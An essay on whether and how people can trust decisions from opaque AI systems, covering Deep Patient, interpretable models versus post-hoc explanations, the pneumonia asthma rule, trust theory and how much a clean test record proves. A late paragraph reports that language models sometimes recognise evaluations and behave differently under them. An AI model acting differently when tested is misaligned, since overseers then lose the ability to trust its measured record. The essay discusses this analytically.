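# Trusting decisions from AI systems that do not reason as people do

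## The question, and how people come to trust one another

An opaque system, or black box, is a computer system whose path from input to output people cannot follow, even when they can inspect its code and internal numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, derives the system's decision rules from examples, in a form that people cannot read. Hospitals, banks, police forces and armies use or are testing such systems for decisions that people used to make alone. When to act on such a system's output, and whether doing so amounts to trusting it, are questions for both computer science and an older literature in philosophy and sociology on how people come to trust each other.

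Will Knight, then senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, put the question to a general audience in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017). He granted that people cannot always explain their own thinking, but wrote that "we find ways to intuitively trust and gauge people". He asked whether people could do the same with machines that think and decide differently from a person, and suggested that using AI might soon require a leap of faith. One of his examples was an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia, which had learned to drive by watching a human. If the car hit a tree or sat still at a green light, its engineers might struggle to find out why. Tommi Jaakkola, an MIT professor who works on applications of machine learning, told Knight that nobody should want to rely on a black box alone for an investment, medical or military decision.

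### Deep Patient

Knight's fullest example was Deep Patient, a program that a group at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built to predict disease from hospital records. Joel Dudley, who led the group, said that plenty of methods were fairly good at this but that Deep Patient was "just way better". It seemed to anticipate schizophrenia, which physicians find notoriously hard to predict. Dudley did not know how it did this, and said of such models that "we don't know how they work".

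In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) turned the records of about 700,000 patients into lists of 41,072 possible entries each, covering diagnoses, drugs, procedures, laboratory tests and the topics of doctors' notes. They blanked out some entries at random and trained a neural network to restore them, which required it to compress each patient's record into 500 numbers that captured how entries tend to occur together. The researchers stacked three such layers, each working on the output of the one below. A second, more conventional program then learned from 200,000 other patients which patterns in the 500 numbers came before each of 78 diseases. For the test, the researchers used the records of 76,214 patients up to the end of 2013 to predict their new diagnoses in 2014. Neither program had been trained on these patients' records.

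The main measure was the chance that the program would rank a patient who developed a disease above one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, compared with 0.659 for the same prediction method applied to the raw records. For schizophrenia, the scores were 0.853 and 0.791. This means much of the signal that puzzled Dudley could be found in the raw records without the deep network.

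The program was "way better" only by comparison, and its absolute performance was modest. When a patient did receive a new diagnosis within 30 days, the program's top guess was correct about 39% of the time. Its F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, was 0.181 out of 1. A 2018 review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, credits the program with over 90% accuracy. That figure is correct, but most patients do not develop most diseases in a given year, so a program that always answered "no" would also look accurate. Knight's account therefore makes the machine sound more powerful than it was, but he was right about the mystery. Miotto and colleagues wrote that such learned features are "not easily interpretable" and proposed adding a separate tool to help clinicians see what had driven a prediction.

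### Three kinds of opacity

Mount Sinai was not hiding anything from Dudley, and he did not lack training. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2016 that debates about algorithms fail to distinguish between several things that keep people from understanding them. *What's happening inside the black box* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) explains her distinction plainly.

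Some opacity is intentional. Google does not publish the details of how it ranks search results, both to keep its commercial advantage and to stop people gaming the ranking. Governments that score citizens for likely tax fraud also want to prevent gaming. Because this opacity is deliberate, people can remove it by changing secrecy laws or appointing auditors to inspect the system for the public. Other opacity comes from technical illiteracy, when the code is public but most people cannot read it. Teaching and specialist journalism help with that. Neither disclosure nor education removes Burrell's remaining kind, intrinsic opacity, because it comes from a mismatch between how the algorithm handles the world and how people understand it. One system can have all three kinds. A bank may keep its credit model secret from applicants who could not have read it anyway, and the bank's own engineers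 may be unable to say why it refused a particular loan.

The intrinsic kind is easiest to see in a neural network, the type of program behind Deep Patient, Nvidia's car and today's chatbots. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the answer to the next layer. In training, a procedure called back-propagation works out how each weight contributed to the error in the final output and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across a great many examples. Anyone can check a single step, since each is ordinary arithmetic. But no weight stands for a rule such as "if the patient has had these tests, suspect that disease", and what a weight does depends on thousands of others. Jaakkola told Knight that a person might understand a very small network, but not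 one with thousands of units in each layer and perhaps hundreds of layers. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* concludes that if nobody knows quite how these networks work, nobody can predict when they might fail.

Knight pointed out that there was no way to ask the car why it had done something. A chatbot, whose text comes from a language model, will answer that question fluently. But Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that the answer doesn't help much, because the words a model produces give no clear view of the machinery that produced them. The post takes its idea of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a process is transparent to a person who can break it into steps and check each one. It also warns that when an office puts a language model into its procedures, the model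 replaces steps that somebody could previously have checked, and the office then redesigns the rest of its work around the model.

Not everyone in the field accepts that intrinsic opacity is a serious obstacle. Regina Barzilay, an MIT professor who develops machine learning for medicine, told Knight in 2017 that she was adding explanations to her own systems. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, she calls the black box problem "a myth" because there are many methods for interpreting a network's results. She also argues that doctors already use plenty of technology they do not understand. If she is right about that, opacity may not matter even when a network cannot be interpreted.

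### What it means to decide differently

Opacity would matter less if the hidden process resembled a human one, because people could then guess at it. A 2015 experiment by Google researchers gives a simple example of how the two can differ. They took a program for recognising objects in photographs and in effect ran it backwards, so that it generated pictures of what it had learned to recognise. When they asked for a dumbbell, Knight reports, the picture included a human arm attached to it, because the program had treated the arm as part of the object.

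No person looks for an arm in order to identify a dumbbell. Yet the cue is a good one as long as most photographs of dumbbells show somebody lifting one, and a program that relied on it would be right most of the time. It would be at risk on a dumbbell lying alone on a gym floor, or on an arm gripping something else. Someone who saw only the correct answers would have no reason to suspect any of this and would naturally suppose that the program knew what a dumbbell was. (The generated pictures do not reveal how heavily the program leaned on the arm when it sorted real photographs, only that the arm had become part of what it associated with the word.)

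Miotto and colleagues gave Deep Patient the number of times a patient had undergone each laboratory test, but left out the results, which a doctor would read. The program could use only the fact that someone had ordered a test. That is often informative, because doctors tend to order unusual tests when they are worried, but it reveals little when everybody gets the test at a routine check-up. The researchers give this as part of the reason the program did badly on high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes, with scores below 0.6. An ordinary doctor with the test results would find these conditions easy.

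Errors can be stranger still. The New Statesman (2019) describes image-recognition programs that mistake a banana for a toaster, an error a toddler would find silly. It also describes programs that classify a puppy as an ostrich after someone has altered the photograph too slightly for the human eye to notice.

### How people come to trust one another

Knight assumed that people can gauge each other, and research on trust suggests how they do it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. It argues that people judge one another's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a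 particular domain, so a patient may trust a surgeon to remove an appendix but not to manage a pension. Benevolence is wishing the person trusting well, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. People can judge a machine's ability fairly easily by testing it, but benevolence and integrity presuppose motives and principles, and philosophers dispute whether machines have any.

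Georg Simmel, a German sociologist writing at the start of the twentieth century, thought that grounds like those in the model could never fully account for trust. In a passage that *Trust in the face of uncertainty* takes as its starting point, he described trust as a hypothesis about how someone will behave that is certain enough to act on. He placed it between knowledge and ignorance, since knowing everything about a person would make trust unnecessary and knowing nothing would leave no basis for it. Simmel also distinguished trust from extrapolation. A farmer believes that his crops will grow because they have grown before, which Simmel called a weak form of inductive knowledge. Trust in a person contains a "further element", which he found hard to describe and likened to religious faith, and which may rest on reasons but is not explained by them.

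The sociologist Guido Möllering built his theory on that remark. In *The Nature of Trust* (2001), he argued that the link between people's grounds for trust and the state of trust is much weaker than researchers commonly assume. *The Leap of Faith* (2006) sorts those grounds into reason, routine and reflexivity, a gradual process in which small steps that go well lead to larger ones. Möllering argues that none of these removes the uncertainty, and that trust would be unnecessary if one did. People instead rely on "suspension", acting as if the remaining doubt had been resolved favourably.

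Möllering's example is the film crew, taken from a 1996 study of "swift trust" by Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer. Specialists who have never met must depend on each other from the first day. They have reasons to expect good work, because the project's success matters to everyone and they may meet again on another set. They can also rely on routine, since a camera operator knows roughly what a sound recordist does. And they work together so intensely that each soon gets evidence about the others. But somebody has to begin before that evidence arrives, and many such groups fail. One objection to the notion of suspension is that it names the gap between evidence and trust without explaining how anyone crosses it. Möllering admits that the notion is vague when he introduces it, and he tries to clarify it with the ideas of acting "as if", bracketing, and a will to believe.

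Anthony Giddens, the British sociologist, also held that trust involves an irreducible leap to commitment. In *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991) he described this leap as bracketing ignorance, meaning that people set aside what they do not know while remaining ignorant of it. He applied this to what he called abstract systems as well as to persons. For example, people sleep upstairs while knowing almost nothing about how architects calculate loads. On this account, people already make the leap of faith that Knight feared from machines whenever they trust each other or an institution, though the grounds for the leap could be stronger or weaker with machines.

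People have several grounds for trusting a stranger. They assume that the stranger is built as they are, and so will tire at the end of a long shift, see roughly what they see, and find hard cases hard. This lets them predict mistakes they have never witnessed. They also watch the stranger's demeanour, taking a doctor's hesitation, for example, as a sign that the diagnosis is uncertain, and they ask others about the stranger's reputation. They know, too, that the stranger has something to lose, whether a licence, a job or future dealings with the same people. Such sanctions reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. Möllering (2005) uses the diary of a publisher negotiating a book deal with a prominent politician to argue that, whatever structures influence the other side, bad faith remains possible and some suspension of doubt is still necessary.

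Few of these grounds for trust apply to an opaque system. Reputation still applies, as a track record of measured performance on past cases. Sanctions can be imposed on the company that sells the system or the official who uses it, but the program itself has no career to protect. Demeanour may mislead, because a chatbot can be fluent and wrong. The largest loss is the assumption of a shared make-up, which the example of the dumbbell with its arm contradicts.

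### Terms, and the answers on offer

Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that it will perform, with no further attitude towards it. Allegra Lab's *Trust* cites a close example from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann: people on a Sunday walk are confident that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them. Luhmann called this "confidence" rather than trust, because trust involves a choice between alternatives. Trust is reliance plus something more, but there is disagreement about what that is.

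Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This is hard because users usually do not know whether the system is right when they have to decide. They can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output with too little checking, despite other evidence at hand, as when a radiologist passes a scan because the software did. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well.

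Knight's question has drawn four main answers. One is that a system must be able to give its reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this view when he told Knight not to trust a machine that explains itself no better than people do. A second is that a record of good performance under proper testing is enough, even without an explanation. A third is that people are opaque too, so it is unfair to ask more of a machine than of a doctor or a judge. The last is that the question is mistaken, because people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

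## The view that a system must be able to give its reasons

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University, had just published a book when Knight visited him. In it he treated the creation of machines that do things their makers cannot explain as a natural part of the evolution of intelligence. But he told Knight that anyone who relies on these systems should understand as well as possible how and why they give their answers, and should be as cautious about a machine's explanations as about another person's. "If it can't do better than us at explaining what it's doing," he said, people should not trust it.

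This sets a higher bar for machines than for people. Knight does not record Dennett's reason, but a machine's explanation may matter more because the machine has no career to lose and does not have a mind like its user's. Dennett's warning also implies that an explanation must be true, not just plausible. Carlos Guestrin, a professor at the University of Washington, had developed a method that could highlight the keywords that led a program to classify an email as coming from a terrorist. Knight pointed out that such explanations always simplify and may leave out something vital.

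### Readable models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this weakness is a reason to stop explaining opaque systems and build interpretable ones instead. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after an opaque system has given its output, usually by building a simpler model that imitates the system. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the system in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which those are.

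An imitation can match a system's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a system uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions using race. The explanation given to a defendant would be that he was high-risk because he was black, although the original system did not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that affected a program's answer, but the map for "Siberian husky" can look nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute". In later slides, Rudin added that explaining a black box "gives it unnecessary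 authority".

Her argument about imitation proves less than she suggests, because an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault. She concedes as much when she describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Even a post-hoc explanation, she writes, would have brought this to light. So such explanations may serve an engineer who is looking for faults across thousands of cases. They serve a defendant less well, since he has only one case and cannot know whether his explanation is among the wrong ones. (Whether explanations improve the decisions of the people who use these systems is a question for experiments.)

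### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many people accept opaque models because they believe such models are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, particularly for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came when the team could read its models, notice errors in the data and correct them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well, and her own team won a prize with one.

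Rudin also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model that has three rules. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, which shows that courts could stop using a secret formula without losing accuracy. But COMPAS is not a product of machine learning, and Rudin acknowledges that it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison does not show that three rules can match a neural network.

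A program called CORELS found those rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

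Rudin gives a technical reason to expect that such short models often exist. She defines the "Rashomon set" as all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because any dataset is finite, many quite different models may fit it about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely one is to be simple. She suspects this is common, but the argument does not guarantee a simple, accurate model for any particular problem.

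### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on the ranking measure used for Deep Patient, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors. The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

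Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Their risk was lower, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

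The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but worried about similar patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. The team therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix it by changing a single weight.

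More testing on the same kind of records would not have revealed the problem, because asthmatics in those records did die less often, and a network that scored them as low-risk would have tested as more accurate. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a pneumonia model containing this pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. This is the best evidence for demanding reasons, because it shows that a system's accuracy can depend on a pattern that will disappear once people act on its predictions.

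By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable method that was more flexible. It gives each factor its own curve, adds a few terms for pairs of factors such as age and cancer, and sums them all to get a patient's risk. Doctors can inspect each curve and delete or redraw any that look dangerous. Trained on one of the original pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients, the method found the asthma pattern again. It also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. It scored 0.857, slightly better than two opaque methods, which scored 0.846 and 0.849. However, the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset, so the result does not show that a readable model could have closed the gap between 0.77 and 0.86 on the other dataset.

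Being able to read a model is also of limited help. When the researchers used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had 4,456 terms. They illustrated it with three patients, showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, so a false rule that sounded sensible might have gone unnoticed.

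### Contesting a decision and answering for it

People subject to a decision need to know the reasons for it in order to challenge it. Court staff enter the information that COMPAS uses, and Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.) A prisoner who cannot see how the answers affect the score will struggle to show that a typing error kept him in jail. With the three-rule model, he would only have to check his age, his sex and his number of prior offences. Judges need to see the calculation too. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges have to consider separately, but Rudin thinks many may not know this. European law gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions, though she doubts that it requires the explanation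 to be accurate.

Reasons also help establish who is responsible for a mistake. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin reports that Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a private company's black box model during the California wildfires of 2018. She says the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not tell whether the data or the method was at fault. Rudin compares the companies that sell such models to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because they profit from their predictions without necessarily bearing the consequences when one is wrong.

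### Systems that reason as their users do

A readable model may still reason in a way that its users would not. Researchers often model people's choices as a weighted sum of factors, but many people interviewed about who should receive a kidney described using thresholds instead. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore go further than Rudin and want systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information, and that report this reasoning truthfully. Such systems would restore some of the similarity that lets people predict one another's mistakes. Keswani and colleagues add that in moral matters people may want a system to act for the right reasons. They cite research on military medics, who would delegate decisions to a colleague with a somewhat different attitude to personal risk. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat were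 often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group.

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States to find out whether they want AI systems to be able to give their reasons, and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary systems and were told to assume that all were equally accurate. The "human-reasoning" and "machine-reasoning" systems both explained themselves accurately, but the first approached problems as "a thoughtful, informed person" would, while the second's reasoning could feel foreign. The "process-hidden" system could not accurately explain how it had reached its answer. A statistically significant majority preferred human reasoning in five of the 16 uses, including bail, the allocation of scarce medical treatment and the choice of military targets. Participants leaned towards machine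 reasoning for software faults, investment risk and credit card fraud.

This is weak evidence about what people would do in practice. The sample was small and American, and participants stated preferences about systems they had never used. The wording also favoured the human-reasoning option, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" and "informed". In a further exercise on self-driving cars and kidney allocation, participants still ranked human reasoning first when machine reasoning was just as easy to understand, but the researchers had described the machine's reasoning as very different from what the participant would want to use. Above all, the researchers assumed equal accuracy, so they did not ask how much accuracy participants would give up for human reasoning. Most participants called accuracy essential.

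The survey also gives some support to Dennett and Rudin over its own authors. Participants rated how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. On a six-point scale, the rating for a clear explanation was 0.80 points higher when the stakes were high, and the rating for correcting errors and biases was 0.76 higher. The rating for deciding as the user would was only 0.37 higher, the smallest difference of the five. A system that copied its user's reasoning would also tend to copy the user's mistakes. Keswani and colleagues try to limit this by aiming to copy how people reason when they are calm and rested, but people can hold false beliefs even then.

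### When only an opaque system performs well enough

If an opaque system is more accurate than any readable one, insisting on reasons will cause more mistakes. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their co-authors argued in the journal Science that the case for requiring explainable medical algorithms "overstates the benefits and undercounts the drawbacks", as HealthExec reported. The pneumonia project shows how many extra mistakes there could be. Based on the scores from the dataset with the wide gap, if one patient died and the other survived in each of 100 pairs, logistic regression would rank 23 pairs the wrong way round and a neural network only 14. Some of those extra mistakes could lead a hospital to send home a patient who needed to be admitted.

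The researchers accepted lower accuracy because they feared harm they could not see or measure. That was a reasonable choice before a first trial on real patients. They may also have given up less useful accuracy than the scores suggest, because part of the networks' advantage could have come from patterns like the asthma rule, which would be useless or dangerous in practice. But nobody could tell how much of the advantage came from such patterns without being able to read the networks.

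The disadvantage of requiring reasons is likely to be greatest for images and free text, because pixels and words do not come in meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her group has built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with examples from its training, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were derived from. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which comparisons mattered without knowing why two patches matched.

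Language models are an even harder case because nobody has a readable substitute with similar abilities. They can write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer, but Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that this text often differs from the computation that produced the answer. If people applied Dennett's rule strictly, they would keep such models out of high-stakes decisions however well the models performed.

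Rudin's own proposal is less strict. For certain high-stakes decisions, she would ban a black box only when an interpretable model performs equally well. She says she has never seen a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but accepts that there may be some. She also suggests a milder rule requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That figure is often missing because, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

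## The view that a tested record is enough

Rudin would ban a black box only when a readable model does equally well, which leaves open what to do when the black box is better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at both the University of Toronto and Google, raised that case on Twitter in February 2020. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that could not explain how it worked but cured 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

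A ban would leave 100 more people uncured for every 1,000 patients. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Hinton had already said it would be a disaster for regulators to insist on an explanation of how an AI system works. He still allowed for testing. University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, which covers a call by Hinton and the physician David Naylor for doctors to embrace AI, includes the condition that hospitals validate such systems, introduce them carefully and assess their impact.

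The example makes the choice easy by stating both cure rates as facts. It also assumes that the rates apply to the person choosing and that everyone agrees on what counts as success. Someone can accept Hinton's conclusion and still doubt that anyone would know these things about a real system.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes a passage in which he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Trials and experience justified the use of both drugs.

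London also thinks that explanations can do harm by keeping bad treatments in use. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they had a plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get something in return for the lost accuracy.

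London reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. He thinks the model correctly predicted who would die under the hospitals' usual care, and that it would have been a mistake to use it to predict who would survive without that care. He proposes approving each system only for the task on which testers have confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

This identifies the error correctly, but somebody still has to notice that the two tasks differ. Caruana's colleagues noticed because they could read the asthma rule. A trial in which the model decided who went home could also have exposed the problem, but only by sending some asthmatics home. Understanding a model helps people decide what to test before anyone gets hurt, so understanding and testing compete less directly than Hinton's example implies.

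Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, argues that patients benefit from a diagnostic system only through what doctors do with its output, so a less accurate system that doctors can interpret may lead to better health than a more accurate one they cannot. In that case, London's phrase "lethal prejudice" would apply instead to the preference for accurate black boxes. But the objection is compatible with London's principle, because it changes the record required from how often the system alone is right to how patients fare when doctors use it.

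Another objection is that a drug acts on a patient's body, whereas a diagnostic system contributes to a decision in which the patient has a say. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* argues that medicine involves relations between people as well as cures, and that patients want to make their own choices or at least share them with a doctor. If nobody can follow or evaluate how a system reached its conclusion, the patient has no reasons to weigh in making that decision.

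### Computational reliabilism

London's argument relies on precedent. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of why a record can justify belief, computational reliabilism, which they take from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. On this theory, people are justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, medical staff may believe the chemotherapy doses calculated by a reliable program even if none of them can trace the calculation.

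The formal version compares two probabilities:

The next result is more likely to be trustworthy if the process behind it is reliable than if the process is unreliable and was right before by luck.

This is almost certainly true, but it sets no minimum. A program that was right 60% of the time would beat a lucky guesser and still be unfit to set chemotherapy doses. The formula also gives no help in telling a reliable process from a lucky one, so the theory depends on its four "reliability indicators":

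- verification and validation, which means comparing a system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Jongsma give most weight to expert knowledge in medicine, where specialists often have the final say.

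Durán and Jongsma reject explanation as a substitute for these indicators. Like Rudin, they object that users have no good reason to believe a second program's explanation of an opaque one. They also reject Rudin's alternative, models that people can read, because it might defeat the purpose of using AI. Rudin's results count against that objection for tabular data, though less so for images. Durán and Jongsma also waver on the need for transparency. They introduce their theory as one that does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

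Their most useful contribution is to separate believing a result from acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects that are hard to justify if the baby never becomes infected. Both groups may believe the prediction and say that they are putting safety first. They disagree about which risk to take, and no record of accurate predictions could settle that.

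Durán and Jongsma use the same distinction to answer the worry about patients' choices. In their view, a system that recommends a single treatment limits the patient's choice whether or not anyone understands how it works. They propose that systems rank several suitable treatments and list the risks of each, so that the doctor can explain what each would mean for the patient instead of explaining the algorithm. A patient who cares more about avoiding pain than about living longer could then choose a treatment that suits her. This would help less if she suspected that the system had overlooked something about her, because neither she nor her doctor could check.

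### How much a clean record proves

If a record is to replace understanding, it has to be long enough. Suppose that a system has handled n cases without a failure, and that the cases are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution to

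(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 100 clean cases, the system might still fail 3% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 clean cases. If one failure occurs during testing, the tester needs roughly 47,000 cases in all.

Testing Hinton's surgeon takes far fewer cases, because the comparison is between two common outcomes. If the machine cured 90 of 100 patients and the human surgeon cured 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their cure rates would run from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. With 400 patients each and the same cure rates, it would narrow to between 5 and 15 points. If a cure is all that counts, it also matters little that the machine occasionally kills a patient in a way no human surgeon would, because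 the cure rate already counts that patient among the uncured 10%.

The rule matters when one failure can do far more harm than one success does good. A weapon that picks the right target 9,999 times and then fires on a crowd does not have a good record, even though its error rate is low. For systems like this, the failures people most want to rule out also take the longest to rule out by testing.

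The condition of independence is also hard to meet. If a program misreads images from one make of scanner, testers won't find the fault by checking that it correctly reads 30,000 scans from a different make. Copies of a program also share its faults, so 30,000 cars running the same software might all make the same mistake on the same morning, which is unlikely with 30,000 human drivers.

### An average can hide a group

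Hinton's 90% could be made up of very different rates. Suppose that the AI surgeon cures 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and 45% of everyone else, while the human cures 80% of both groups. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| Patients | Cured by the AI surgeon | Cured by the human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in the larger group | 855 | 720 |
| 100 in the smaller group | 45 | 80 |
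| All 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

The AI surgeon is still better on average, and a ban would still mean 100 fewer cures. But a patient in the smaller group who chose it because of its average would cut her chance of a cure from 80% to 45%. If the hospital knew about the groups, it could send the smaller group to the human surgeon and cure 935 people, more than either surgeon would cure alone.

Testers can find such a group by breaking the results down, if they think of the right division. Age and sex are obvious, but the group might consist of people with an old scar in an awkward place, or people whose scans came from a particular clinic. A readable model may hint at where to look, but with an opaque one testers have to guess. Every division also leaves them with fewer cases. A group that makes up 1% of 1,000 patients has only ten people in it. If the AI surgeon cured 45% of patients like these,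 a standard test on a sample of ten would fail to rule out a cure rate of 80% about a quarter of the time. Testers who examine many small groups will also find some that look bad by chance.

### What a record assumes

However large and detailed a record is, it covers only past cases, so anyone who relies on the system in new cases assumes that they resemble the old ones. Researchers call a mismatch between the two distribution shift. *Building a house without foundations?*, a study based on interviews with intensive-care doctors in 24 countries, quotes several who would accept an unexplained system with good results. One thought that everybody would be happy with a black box that worked, but only until it stopped working or people began to use it for "unintended cases". Another said they would be comfortable using a system without an explanation if there was evidence that it worked, but still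 thought explanations were probably important as a general rule.

Moving a system to another hospital may change its reliability. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A tested record therefore describes how reliable a system is in a particular setting.

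A tested record also applies only to the version that was tested. London's comparison with drugs is weakest here, because a lithium tablet contains the same substance every year, whereas a company can change its software overnight and keep the name. The new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. Strictly, the count of clean cases restarts from zero. A hospital that could check 1,000 cases a day would need a month to get back to 30,000, and by then the company might have released another update. Testers can save effort by rerunning old cases on the new version, but that shows only that it handles those cases.

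The remaining assumption is that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. This was a safe assumption for Deep Patient, which received a list of numbers about a patient and could not distinguish a test from a real case. Language models receive far more information about their circumstances. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and that this can change how they behave. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not correct the error, because the 3/n rule would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

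### Handling a system as one handles a dog

Dog handlers face a version of this problem, because they cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, and a dog with an excellent record can still do something unexpected in a strange place. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers and other professionals regard themselves as handlers of opaque AI systems rather than users. He thinks familiarity matters more than transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders similarly learn to sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can name the fault.

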